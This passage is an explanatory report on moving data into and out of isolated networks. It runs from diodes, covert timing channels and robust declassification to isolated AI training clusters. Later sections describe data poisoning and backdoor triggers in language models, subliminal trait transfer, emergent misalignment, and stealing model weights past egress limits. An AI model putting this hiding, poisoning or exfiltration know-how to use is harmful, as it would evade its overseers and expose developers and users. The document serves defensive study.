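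Restricting what may leave helps both human reviewers and automated filters. A reviewer who expects twelve pictures of cooling fans will notice a graph of radio power, and a filter can check a ship's position against an exact definition rather than infer its meaning. The State Department started with cables because they have a consistent structure, and expected emails and their attachments to be harder. However, restrictions like these mean people can send only what fits the format.

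### Data that someone has hidden

All these error rates come from material that nobody had disguised. A thief can hide data where a reviewer won't find it. For example, a BMP image, one of the five formats that the American manual allows, stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. Changing a value by one makes no visible difference, so a program can hide one bit of data in each value. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels can therefore hold about 6.2 million hidden bits, enough for some 250 pages of plain text. Saving the image as a JPEG would destroy data hidden this way, but other methods hide data in JPEGs.

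Two careful reviewers who knew the radar perfectly would approve the picture. Special software can sometimes detect the changes that hide data in it by statistical analysis, but is less likely to when the thief hides only a little.

Even a rigid format can carry hidden data. Suppose a malicious program on the navy's Secret network can set the last digit of both the latitude and the longitude in a ship's position report, which goes out every minute. Those two digits could carry about 1,200 characters of stolen text a day. Every message would pass the filter, and a person reading the log would see a ship moving normally. The navy can close this particular gap without detecting anything if a machine that the program can't access rounds every position before it leaves.

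## Does closing one direction make the other safe?

The malicious program that altered the navy's position reports had to get onto the Secret network before it could send anything out. Physically blocking one direction may therefore reduce the risk in the other. This approach suits some networks better than others, and some risk always remains.

### A diode pointing in and a diode pointing out

A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so nothing can travel back through the fibre, whatever software the two networks run. The diode guarantees only that data flows one way. It doesn't check the content, so a malicious PDF or a Secret paragraph can still pass in the permitted direction.

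The defence ministry would set up its diode to let data in but not out. Patches and news reports could then reach the Secret network, but nothing could leave through the link. The diode would therefore enforce the Bell-LaPadula rule in hardware. Agent.btz could have entered this way, but its signals to its operators would not have got out. The diode would hinder a program like Stuxnet much less, because Stuxnet carries everything it needs for sabotage. The ministry would still depend on scanning and conversion to protect the integrity of its data and machines.

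An electricity company, by contrast, usually worries more about what gets in than what gets out. Its head office wants logs and turbine readings from a power station, but nobody outside should be able to send commands to the turbines. The company therefore points its diode outward, which enforces Biba's rule. Nobody can attack the station through that link, because nothing can travel inward, not even the request that opens an ordinary connection. However, the diode doesn't prevent disclosure, because whatever a careless employee or a malicious program puts on the sending machine will arrive at head office.

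| Diode points | Blocks on that link | Lets through | Leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| into the sensitive network | theft of data, and an implant's reports to its makers | malicious code | integrity and availability |
| out of the sensitive network | attacks from outside | secrets | confidentiality |

Both rows assume that the diode is the only route, but it seldom is. The power station's computers need patches, so staff who cannot send them through the diode will bring them in on a USB drive. The ministry still has to get its report to the aid agency. An organisation can install two diodes, one in each direction, with separate filters. This keeps the two flows apart, so a fault in the import filter does not open the export path. But the pair also forms a loop, in which an implant could receive commands through one diode and return files through the other. The filters would then be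 the only barrier to the implant's makers, as they were before the organisation installed the diodes.

### Why a sender wants receipts

Even an organisation that only needs to import data will want a little to flow back. On an ordinary network, the receiving computer acknowledges each message, and the sender repeats any that go unacknowledged. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) explained that messages from a less sensitive network to a more sensitive one are unreliable without acknowledgements, but that sending acknowledgements can leak information back to the less sensitive network.

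The two researchers, both at the US Naval Research Laboratory, looked at two ways of doing without acknowledgements. In a *blind write-up*, the low computer writes each message into a buffer on the high side and receives no reply, as with an inward diode. If the high computer has crashed, the low one keeps sending and the messages are lost. In a *read-down*, the high computer collects messages from a buffer on the low side. The low computer gets no confirmation that a message has been collected, so it has to estimate when to delete it. If the high computer checks too rarely, it misses messages, and if it checks constantly, it wastes processing time.

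People who run diodes can compensate for lost messages by sending everything more than once. If a link loses one message in a thousand at random, sending each message twice cuts the loss to one in a million. But the second copy doesn't help if the receiving machine is switched off when both are sent.

Even an acknowledgement that only confirms a message's arrival can carry other information through its timing, which the high computer controls. This is a *covert channel*, a way of passing information through a system feature not meant to carry it. An implant on the Secret network could acknowledge quickly to send a 0 and slowly to send a 1, while a cooperating program on the low side measures the delays. American criteria for highly trusted computers required a search for such channels, and the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted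 Systems* (1993) advised manufacturers and evaluators on how to meet the requirement.

If the link carries 100 acknowledgements a second and the implant hides one bit in each, it leaks 100 bits a second. At that rate, the implant can send a 256-bit encryption key in 2.56 seconds. In a day it can send 8.64 million bits, or about a megabyte, which is some 350 pages of plain text.

This is a ceiling, because slow acknowledgements take longer than fast ones. Kang and Moskowitz calculated the exact rate. Let a 0 take time *t* and a 1 take 2*t*, and let N(*k*) be the number of different sequences that the implant can send in time *k*. Each sequence ends either in a 0, which leaves *k* − *t* for the rest, or in a 1, which leaves *k* − 2*t*. So

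N(*k*) = N(*k* − *t*) + N(*k* − 2*t*).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, so N grows by a factor of about 1.618 in each interval *t*. The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, or 0.69 bits per interval. If *t* is a hundredth of a second, the implant can send 69 bits a second. Using many different delays instead of two raises the capacity towards a limit of 100 bits a second.

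Engineers traditionally rated covert channels by capacity, but Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not a sufficient measure of the threat. For example, an implant that leaks a megabyte a day would need about 25 years to send a ten-gigabyte database. If its makers already have an encrypted copy, however, the implant needs to send only the key, which takes under three seconds.

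### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz's solution is a device called the Pump, which sits between the two computers. It accepts messages from the low side, holds up to *n* of them in a queue, and passes them on to the high side. As soon as the Pump has stored a message, it sends an acknowledgement to the low computer, which can then delete its copy. The high computer sends its acknowledgements only to the Pump. Each message has a number, so the Pump can detect a duplicate if the low computer resends a message because of a crash.

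The queue alone does not close the channel. An implant on the high side can stop accepting messages until the queue fills. The Pump then has no room for another message until the implant accepts one, so the implant again controls the timing of the acknowledgements.

To counter this, the Pump also delays its acknowledgements by random amounts. It keeps a moving average of how long the high computer took to acknowledge its last *m* messages, and sets the delays so that the low computer gets acknowledgements at about the same average rate. The low side then rarely sends faster than the high side receives, so the queue seldom fills. The randomness obscures any remaining pattern. Most of the delays are short, but they have no natural maximum. If the Pump never added more than a second, for example, the implant could hold up a message for longer than that, and the accomplice would know for certain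 that the wait was a signal.

On a network with no implant, these measures barely affect performance, because the low computer gains little by sending faster than the high one can receive. They slow an implant's signalling greatly. In one strategy that Kang and Moskowitz consider, the implant responds quickly *m* times to bring the average down, stalls for the same length of time to let the queue fill, and then sends its signal. If *m* is 100 and each response takes a hundredth of a second, one signal takes about two seconds, and the random delay may still garble it.

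Kang and Moskowitz conclude that the Pump cuts the channel's capacity to less than 1/*n* of what it was. With a queue of 100 messages, the 100 bits a second become less than one, and a day's leak falls from a megabyte to at most 11 kilobytes, or between three and four pages. That is a great improvement for a ministry worried about documents, but it does much less to protect keys, since 256 bits would still get out in a little over four minutes. They also argue, but do not prove, that the bound should hold when an implant ignores the queue and signals just by shifting the moving average.

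The laboratory went on to build the Pump. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005) recount its history in *The Pump*, including the difficulties of manufacturing and certifying it. The Pump is bound to be harder to certify than a diode. An inspector can see that a diode has no light source at the receiving end, but the Pump does send signals back, so someone has to establish that it sends back only acknowledgements. An organisation that can tolerate sending everything twice and losing the occasional file is probably better off with the diode.

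### What attackers have actually used

Covert channels don't need a network link. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, describes how a program on an isolated computer can leak data by controlling the power to its USB ports, for example through changes in how a phone charges. Researchers regularly publish such demonstrations, but nearly all of them start with malicious code already running on the isolated machine, so somebody must first have let it in.

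Attackers seem to prefer simpler methods than physical channels like SPECTER. ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware *frameworks* for air-gapped networks, meaning sets of malicious programs that work together to cross the gap. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across, and ESET found no case of such a channel in a real attack. More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or Windows's autorun feature on the drive, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread to others.

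About half of the frameworks carried data only outward. These programs arrive with a fixed task, such as copying every document of a certain type, and their makers cannot send them new commands, so a total ban on further imports would not hinder them once they are inside. The other half could also receive commands, although most supported only a few.

All 17 frameworks were built for espionage, but this is partly because of how ESET chose them. It counted only malware with a hidden way of communicating across the gap, so a purely destructive program that never reports back would be left out. The survey also covers only malware that somebody has detected. Security companies find much new malware through data from their customers' machines, and isolated machines send none, a limitation ESET acknowledges. The survey is therefore a strong reason to deal with USB drives first, but weaker evidence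 that nobody uses the exotic channels.

In 2024 ESET described a group it calls GoldenJackal, which it could not tie to any particular state. The group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and a government organisation in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024, with a different set of tools each time. At the embassy, one USB drive served both directions:

1. Someone plugs the drive into an infected computer that is on the internet. A worm copies itself and a program called GoldenDealer onto the drive, probably disguised as one of the user's own folders.
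2. The user plugs the drive into the isolated computer and opens the false folder. GoldenDealer installs itself and writes a description of the computer to a hidden folder on the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sends the description to the attackers' server. The server replies with programs chosen for the isolated machine.
4. On the drive's next visit to the isolated computer, GoldenDealer runs those programs without anyone having to click.

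Another tool took stolen files from the drive and sent them to the attackers. ESET never saw the worm or whatever copied the files onto the drive inside the isolated network. It inferred both from the rest of the evidence.

The write-protect test in the American import rules would break this loop at the second step. GoldenDealer might get past both malware scans and run, but it couldn't write its description to the drive, so the attackers would not learn that it had arrived or what to send next. But a program that already contained its instructions could still do damage.

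USB drives have remained the usual route since the survey. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, analyses tools that the security company Zscaler found in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. One tool hides the files on a drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts of the same names. Another carries commands in and results out in a hidden folder disguised as the Windows recycle bin. Park works from the code and names no isolated network that the tools reached, so the analysis is stronger evidence of the group's aims than of its success.

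In one confirmed infection, Japanese army personnel used a USB drive carrying a Chinese virus on a classified system for nearly a year, until February 2025, according to 中央社's *隨身碟藏中國病毒 日本自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency that cites the newspaper Nikkei. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) reports that the army later found that a member had brought in the drive from outside its official supply and that nobody had scanned it before use. A diode on the network cable would not have kept this virus out, because it came in on the USB drive.

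### When a compromised machine prepares the export

Even if a ministry bans USB drives and installs its data diode so that data can only flow in, an implant could still have one way to send data out, through the exports the ministry approves.

The people who checked the radar slides used a computer on the Secret network. If an implant controls that computer, it also controls what they see. It could display twelve harmless pictures and write different ones to the disc, much as Stuxnet showed the control room old sensor readings. A second person in the room would see the same harmless pictures.

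The technical checks have the same weakness when they run on the same machine. A command that compares each copy with its original will report a match if the implant has altered both files or the command itself. Signing the file doesn't help if the implant swaps it after the approver clicks "sign" but before the software calculates the signature, because every later check will succeed.

Import controls protect secrets as well as machines. A scan that stops an implant at the boundary also prevents it from showing export reviewers a false screen a year later. Export controls do less to protect machines. Strict checks can keep an implant from receiving commands or sending data out, but they don't stop it from wrecking a database.

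The ministry can reduce its dependence on the export computer by doing the final check on a separate machine, built from trusted software and connected to nothing. The agent could open the finished disc there and let the reviewers see the pictures again. The machine has to count as Secret, because the disc may turn out to hold secrets. It could also re-save each picture in a lower-quality format to destroy hidden data. This requires one more computer and adds a few minutes to each transfer. The disc might carry an exploit for the second machine, so the ministry should rebuild that machine often. Reviewers may also still overlook a secret in plain sight.

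### Who decides what is released?

Computer scientists who study how information moves through programs call lowering a secrecy label *declassification* and its counterpart, raising an integrity label, *endorsement*. In these terms, the reviewer declassifies the ministry's report, and the administrators endorse its patch.

In 2001 Zdancewic and Myers proposed a condition for safe declassification called *robust declassification*. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that it essentially requires that attackers be unable to affect what information a system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes with the system therefore learns no more than one who only watches. An auditor can then check what a robust system releases when nobody is attacking, without having to imagine every possible attack.

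Here is a system that fails the test. A program on the Secret network releases one file each morning, the weather forecast, and it reads the name of that file from a settings file that staff import from the internet. An attacker changes the name in the settings from "forecast" to "agents", and the next morning the program releases the list of agents. The attacker had no access to the list and no power to declassify anything. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give an even shorter example:

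*p* := *u* × *s*

The attacker can see *p* and change *u*, but cannot see the secret *s*. While *u* is 0, *p* is also 0, so an attacker who only watches learns nothing. An attacker who sets *u* to 1 can read the secret directly from *p*. In both examples, keeping untrusted input away from the decision fixes the problem, for instance by letting only the release authority edit the settings file.

Robust declassification makes secrecy depend on integrity. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) adds the reverse condition, which makes integrity depend on secrecy. This condition, *transparent endorsement*, forbids anyone to endorse information that its supplier could not have read. The paper gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but in a badly designed system he can still submit "Alice's bid plus one" as his own, without being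 able to read the result. If the auctioneer endorses it, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Transparent endorsement forbids that endorsement because Bob could not have read the bid he supplied.

A release office could use the same idea. If a request supposedly from the aid agency mentions a code name known only on the Secret network, the agency probably did not write it without help, and nobody should trust it until they know who wrote it.

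A system that meets both conditions has *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one encrypted message into a related one. Kanniwadi and Myers restate the property as a comparison between two attackers. Both can alter untrusted data, but only one can make the alterations depend on secrets that the attacker cannot see, as Bob did. A program is secure if this extra ability gives the attacker no advantage.

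They also give a computer-checked proof that in any program that passes their automated check, an attacker can achieve no more than someone who can interfere only at the points where labels change. This supports the practice of focusing scrutiny on imports and exports. But the result covers programs written in a small language designed for the purpose, and the ministry's network runs ordinary office software that nobody has checked this way.

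Robustness is also narrower than safety. If a reviewer overlooks a Secret paragraph and no attacker influenced the release, the declassification still counts as robust. The strict condition forbids some useful releases, because an analyst who answers a question from the aid agency is letting an outsider influence what goes out. Myers and colleagues therefore define a weaker version, *qualified robustness*, in which a program may use untrusted input in a release after explicitly endorsing it. Someone then has to decide which inputs to endorse. Their definitions also leave out timing, so a system could satisfy them while an implant sends out a key in the delays between acknowledgements.

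## What can enter an isolated AI training cluster with its data and software?

Suppose an AI company trains its models on an isolated cluster of thousands of specialised chips in one building, with no connection to the internet or to the company's offices. The cluster is the high side, so its engineers must import whatever they need from outside. The defence ministry mostly imports patches and documents, which staff can check one at a time. The AI company imports more text than anyone could read, and it uses that text to change how a program behaves.

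### What has to come in

AI companies don't usually publish what they bring into their clusters, so the sizes and intervals below are rough estimates. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites a rumour that the training data for GPT-4, a model released in 2023, exceeded ten terabytes. RAND also estimates that leading models have terabytes of *weights*, the numbers learned in training that give a model its abilities.

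| Import | Rough size | How often | What the cluster does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, images and other data | ten terabytes or more | in bulk before a training run, then in smaller batches | reads it |
| Code and libraries | up to tens of gigabytes | the company's own code daily, outside libraries every few weeks | runs it |
| Drivers and firmware | up to a few gigabytes | every few months, sooner after a security flaw | runs it, with high privileges |
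| Existing models | gigabytes to terabytes | a few times a year | reads or runs it, depending on the file format |

*Libraries* are ready-made code that programmers build on, and *drivers* let the operating system control the chips. The company imports existing models to train them further or use them to write and grade training data.

People cannot review all the data and software that enter the cluster. Ten terabytes of plain text is about 1.7 trillion words, which would take one person more than 12,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute.

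### Malicious code in a library

Software imported to run on the cluster carries the same risk as the ministry's patch, but there is much more of it. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a leading AI laboratory's code can run to billions of lines. An outside library usually depends on other libraries, so an engineer who asks for one may import dozens, written by people the company has never dealt with.

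PyTorch Lightning is a free library that simplifies the training of AI models. In late April 2026, attackers published a malicious version, 2.6.3, on the public index from which Python programmers download libraries. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), rates the incident's severity 9.8 out of 10. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hidden code ran as soon as a program loaded the library. It downloaded more software from the internet, then searched the computer for passwords and cloud account keys. It also let the attackers run their own commands. Microsoft saw it on only a few devices, and the maintainers soon removed it. In early May they still didn't know how the attackers had got in.

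On an isolated cluster, this particular program would have stalled at the download, and it could not have sent any passwords out. But engineers normally fetch and test a library on a connected computer before they import it. The program would have stolen that computer's passwords, and the attackers could have tampered with whatever the computer prepared for import next.

The company could have avoided version 2.6.3 by importing only releases that are at least a few weeks old, since other users would have discovered the problem first. A waiting period would have done little against the SolarWinds back door, which went unnoticed for months. Waiting also leaves known bugs unpatched for longer. It is still an easy precaution, and the delay is less risky for an isolated cluster than for most systems, because attackers on the internet can't reach the cluster's bugs directly.

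### Model files that run code

A model's weights are only numbers, but loading them is often riskier than opening a table because of *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and the computer loads the file by carrying them out. The instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs operating system commands. An attacker can therefore put a program in what looks like a model, and it will run when somebody loads the file.

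JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counted about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a more recent case, from March 2026, in which a file posed as a version of Qwen2, a well-known Chinese model. The file contained no weights, only code that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. A check on file size would have exposed it, because the file was about ten kilobytes and even the smallest real Qwen2 is roughly a gigabyte.

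The better remedy is a file format that cannot express commands. Hugging Face released one in 2022, SafeTensors, which stores only the values of the weights, so a program that loads the file just reads numbers into memory. The loading program could still contain a bug that a malformed file exploits, but the format is simple enough for outside auditors to examine thoroughly, and they have done so.

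Model publishers have been slow to move away from pickle files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% still contained pickle files in March 2025. About 21% offered no other format. Scanners for pickle files mostly look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and the researchers built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Loading pickle files with a program that permits only a short list of harmless functions is stricter, but this failed for at least one model in 15% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled. The PickleBall tool uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need. In the researchers' test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded about 80% of the 252 harmless ones.

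The company can refuse pickle files at the boundary. If it needs a model that exists only as a pickle, it can convert the file to SafeTensors on a disposable machine outside the cluster. The conversion removes any code but leaves the weights unchanged, including anything that somebody has trained into them.

### When the text is the attack

A language model is trained to predict each next *token* (a word or part of a word) in the passages it is given. The training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right token more likely, and after enough passages the model writes like its training data. Someone who can add text to that data can therefore influence what the model does, without any code or exploiting a bug. This is called *data poisoning*, and its most worrying result is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain *trigger*, such as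 an odd phrase. The model acts normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens, they would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next, and more for larger models.

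Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, each with a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained a model three times for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

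The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred poisoned documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The team measured the backdoor's effect by how improbable the models' output became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale already meant visibly broken text, and the backdoored models exceeded 200.

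The same pattern held in *fine-tuning*, the shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers planted a more harmful backdoor at this stage, which made a model obey dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed.

These results show that dilution is a poor defence, at least for models of up to 13 billion weights, but not that anyone could plant a backdoor in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who could already alter the training data, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive later fine-tuning. Most of the behaviours they planted were simple, and a backdoor that made a model sabotage a particular kind of task might need many more examples.

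### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could have spotted the gibberish in the poisoned documents, but would see nothing wrong with the training data in *subliminal learning*, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher, but nobody tells it about owls. When the experimenters later ask for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

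Nobody has settled how the student model picks up the preference. One proposal is that a model cannot raise the probability of "owl" without also slightly changing the probabilities of some unrelated tokens, including certain numbers, and that the student learns the preference from those changes. That would help explain why the effect is strongest when the two models share their starting weights.

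How much subliminal learning matters for real training is also disputed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on, or *adapter*. The researchers found the effect only with adapters of a suitable size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones it had trained with, and in under 1% when they named a different company's model.

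Feng and colleagues found a similar gap. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, a student model named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest possible adapter and 3% of the time when they trained all its weights. They argue that adapters are not the cause, because other ways of limiting how far a model moves from its starting point also strengthened the effect, as did adding more examples. The effect can still occur when all the weights are trained, but it takes far more data than with a small adapter.

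This evidence favors Feng and colleagues' explanation of the cause, which is the more worrying one for a company with a large cluster because it trains on far more than 25,800 examples. The need for shared starting weights is more reassuring. An outsider can't easily obtain the unreleased model that a company is about to train further, so a hostile teacher would usually have to be one of the company's own earlier models. A company that builds on a freely downloadable model lacks this protection, because an attacker can download the same one.

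A company can't clear a batch of training data just by screening it, or by training a trial model on that batch alone. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that has little effect by itself can create a backdoor when it is combined with clean data in the training set.

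### Why the usual import checks miss it

Malware scanners look for code, so they miss poisoned documents, which contain none. Converting a web page to plain text removes its scripts but keeps its words, which the training program uses. A digital signature doesn't help either, because the author who signed the document may be the attacker.

Biba's low-water mark policy would give a model trained on the open web the same integrity level as the least trustworthy page in its training data, and forbid it to modify anything ranked higher. No AI company could work that way, since companies now use their models to write much of their own code. But the concern behind the policy is right, because a model may carry the low integrity of its training data into places where the data itself could never go.

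Isolation does little to stop a backdoor in a model. Unlike agent.btz, the backdoor sends nothing while the cluster is running, so an inward-pointing diode would not hinder it. The company built the cluster to produce the model, and when it releases the finished model, it carries the backdoor out in the weights. The attacker can then use the public product like any other customer and type the trigger.

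An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack. A malicious library running on the cluster could add poisoned documents to the data after all filtering was complete. Even if the library could never contact the attacker over the network, its effects would still reach them through the product.

### What the company can do

The company can keep *provenance records* of where each document came from and when the company collected it, along with a short value calculated from the document's contents, which lets the company detect later changes. The records can't show whether the original author was honest. They are more useful after the company discovers a poisoned document and wants to find everything else that came from the same source. Repairing the model is still expensive. The company can go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on any poisoned documents, but no such copy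 exists if those documents were scattered through the data. The company may then have to train again from the start, and RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4.

Filtering is more promising against crude poison. Companies already discard a lot of web text as junk, and a filter for incoherent writing would probably have caught most of the documents in the gibberish experiment. But only a small number have to get through for the attack to work. If 250 are enough, the attacker has to plant 2,500 when the filter catches 90% and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Planting 25,000 without being noticed might be hard.

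Filters do worse when nothing in the text looks wrong. In a variant of subliminal learning called *phantom transfer*, a teacher model answers ordinary questions, and a language model that knows which preference to look for removes any answer that hints at it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Later investigators found that those answers contained faint traces of it, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data. Better filters may therefore catch this kind of transfer, but lists of numbers contain no such traces for a reader to find.

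Testing the finished model avoids the need to judge the data, but the tester has to find the trigger. If the trigger is any three words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32 years. Testers needn't try every combination, because researchers are developing methods to detect backdoors from a model's internal workings and to elicit them. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but they describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning as inconclusive. A company may not look very hard for backdoors because, as Nevo points out, one that a foreign state plants for use in wartime doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

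Perhaps the best protection is that an outside attacker doesn't know which pages a laboratory will collect, which of them its filters will drop, or what later training will do to the model. Stuxnet's makers faced a similar problem and seem to have solved it by stealing the plant's designs. Poisoning training data is easier, partly because some sources are in nearly everyone's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of one widely used public dataset, well over a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An attacker can also leave poisoned pages on the web for years and try the trigger on each new model.

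The company can rely much less on ignorance to protect it from the people who supply its fine-tuning data, often outside contractors, because they know what their work is for. But that data is small enough to check. Reading 100,000 examples at a minute each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. The company could afford to have two people read every example independently, and it could reject any that people can't interpret, such as long lists of numbers from another model.

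## What has to leave an isolated AI training cluster, and can it be checked?

The AI company built its isolated cluster to produce a model, so the model eventually has to leave it. Smaller exports start long before then, because people elsewhere have to repair the chips, judge the model's progress and use what the researchers learn. A reviewer can read some of these exports in half an hour, but the most valuable export, the model itself, is a file of about a trillion numbers that nobody knows how to read.

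### Four kinds of export

Companies publish little about what leaves their clusters, so the sizes below are rough estimates for a cluster of 10,000 chips that trains a model with a trillion weights.

| Export | Rough size | Who needs it | What it could disclose | Can a person review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and training logs | 100 megabytes a day | the company's engineers, the chip maker | the scale and settings of the training run | no, but a filter can check the format |
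| Evaluation results | 100 kilobytes of scores, 50 megabytes of answers | managers, safety staff, regulators | what an unreleased model can do | the scores, yes; the answers, only a sample |
| Research findings | 50 kilobytes a note | researchers at other sites | training methods | yes, if the reviewer knows the field |
| Model weights | one terabyte | the computers that run the product | the whole model, and some of its training data | no |

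The raw logs are much larger than the table suggests. If each chip records 20 measurements, such as temperature and memory use, once a second at four bytes each, the cluster produces about 69 gigabytes a day. Exporting one set of readings every 12 minutes reduces that to about 100 megabytes. The chip maker needs the readings to find out why chips fail. A rival could use them to learn how many chips the company is using and when a training run began. The training logs would also reveal settings that the company may have spent months finding.

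As text, 100 megabytes is about 17 million words, which would take one person 1,100 hours to read. A filter can check the data instead, as it could with the navy's position reports. It can also round every temperature to a whole degree, which leaves less room for hidden data.

*Evaluations* are tests that developers give a model to find out what it can do. Scores from 200 tests on 50 saved versions of the model come to 10,000 numbers, and a person can confirm in an afternoon that the file holds nothing else. The model's answers are harder to check. Reading 10,000 answers of five kilobytes each would take about 550 hours, so people can only sample them. Some answers may be dangerous in themselves, for example if the model gave useful help when tested on making a biological weapon. A rival could also train its own model to imitate the answers, which developers call *distillation*.

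A reviewer can read a 50-kilobyte research note, about 8,000 words, in half an hour, but has to recognise which sentence gives away something valuable. The expert who checked the radar slides could use a government guide to what was secret. An AI company has to write its own guide, which may not cover what a researcher discovers this week. The few people who understand a new method well enough to judge it may also be the ones who want to share it. Some findings are also short enough for a researcher to carry out in memory, such as that a certain change to the training data halves the cost of a run.

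### Why a slow link protects weights but not ideas

The weights are so much larger than the other exports that the company can protect them with an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, 93 days at 1 megabit a second, and 25 years at 10 kilobits a second.

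Even the slowest of these links can carry the 100 megabytes of logs each day. A thief who replaced all the logs with stolen weights would need 10,000 days, or 27 years, to copy out the whole model, and the engineers would notice on the first day that their logs had stopped. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of the logs would need about 2,700 years. The cap slows a thief even if nobody notices the theft, whereas an alarm on unusual downloads helps only if it goes off and somebody responds.

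The same link hardly protects ideas. The 50-kilobyte note is 0.05% of one day's logs, so even a thief limited to 1% of the log traffic could send it in 72 minutes. Any cap low enough to block the note would also block the logs.

The thief may not need the full terabyte, either. These are the times for someone who can use the entire 100 megabytes a day:

| What the thief sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
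| A trillion weights at eight bits each | 1 terabyte | 27 years |
| The same weights at four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 14 years |
| A smaller model, with 30 billion weights at four bits each | 15 gigabytes | 150 days |
| 100,000 of the model's answers | 500 megabytes | 5 days |
| An adapter | 100 megabytes | 1 day |
| A note on a training method | 50 kilobytes | 43 seconds |

Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the model somewhat worse, but developers often accept that to save memory, and a thief probably would too. Even then, the theft would take 14 years, far longer than a model stays valuable. The risk is greater for the smaller models that companies often train to imitate their best model at a lower running cost. Stealing one would take 150 days, which may be soon enough for it to be worth stealing. If the company has only fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, the thief needs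 just the adapter, which holds what the fine-tuning added. The company therefore has to set its cap by the smallest thing it needs to protect, and for an adapter no practical cap is low enough.

An egress limit also applies only to the network link. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and Manning carried hundreds of thousands of files home on a memory card. A company that limits its outbound link to 10 kilobits a second gains little unless it also controls drives and searches people at the door.

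### Egress limits at Anthropic

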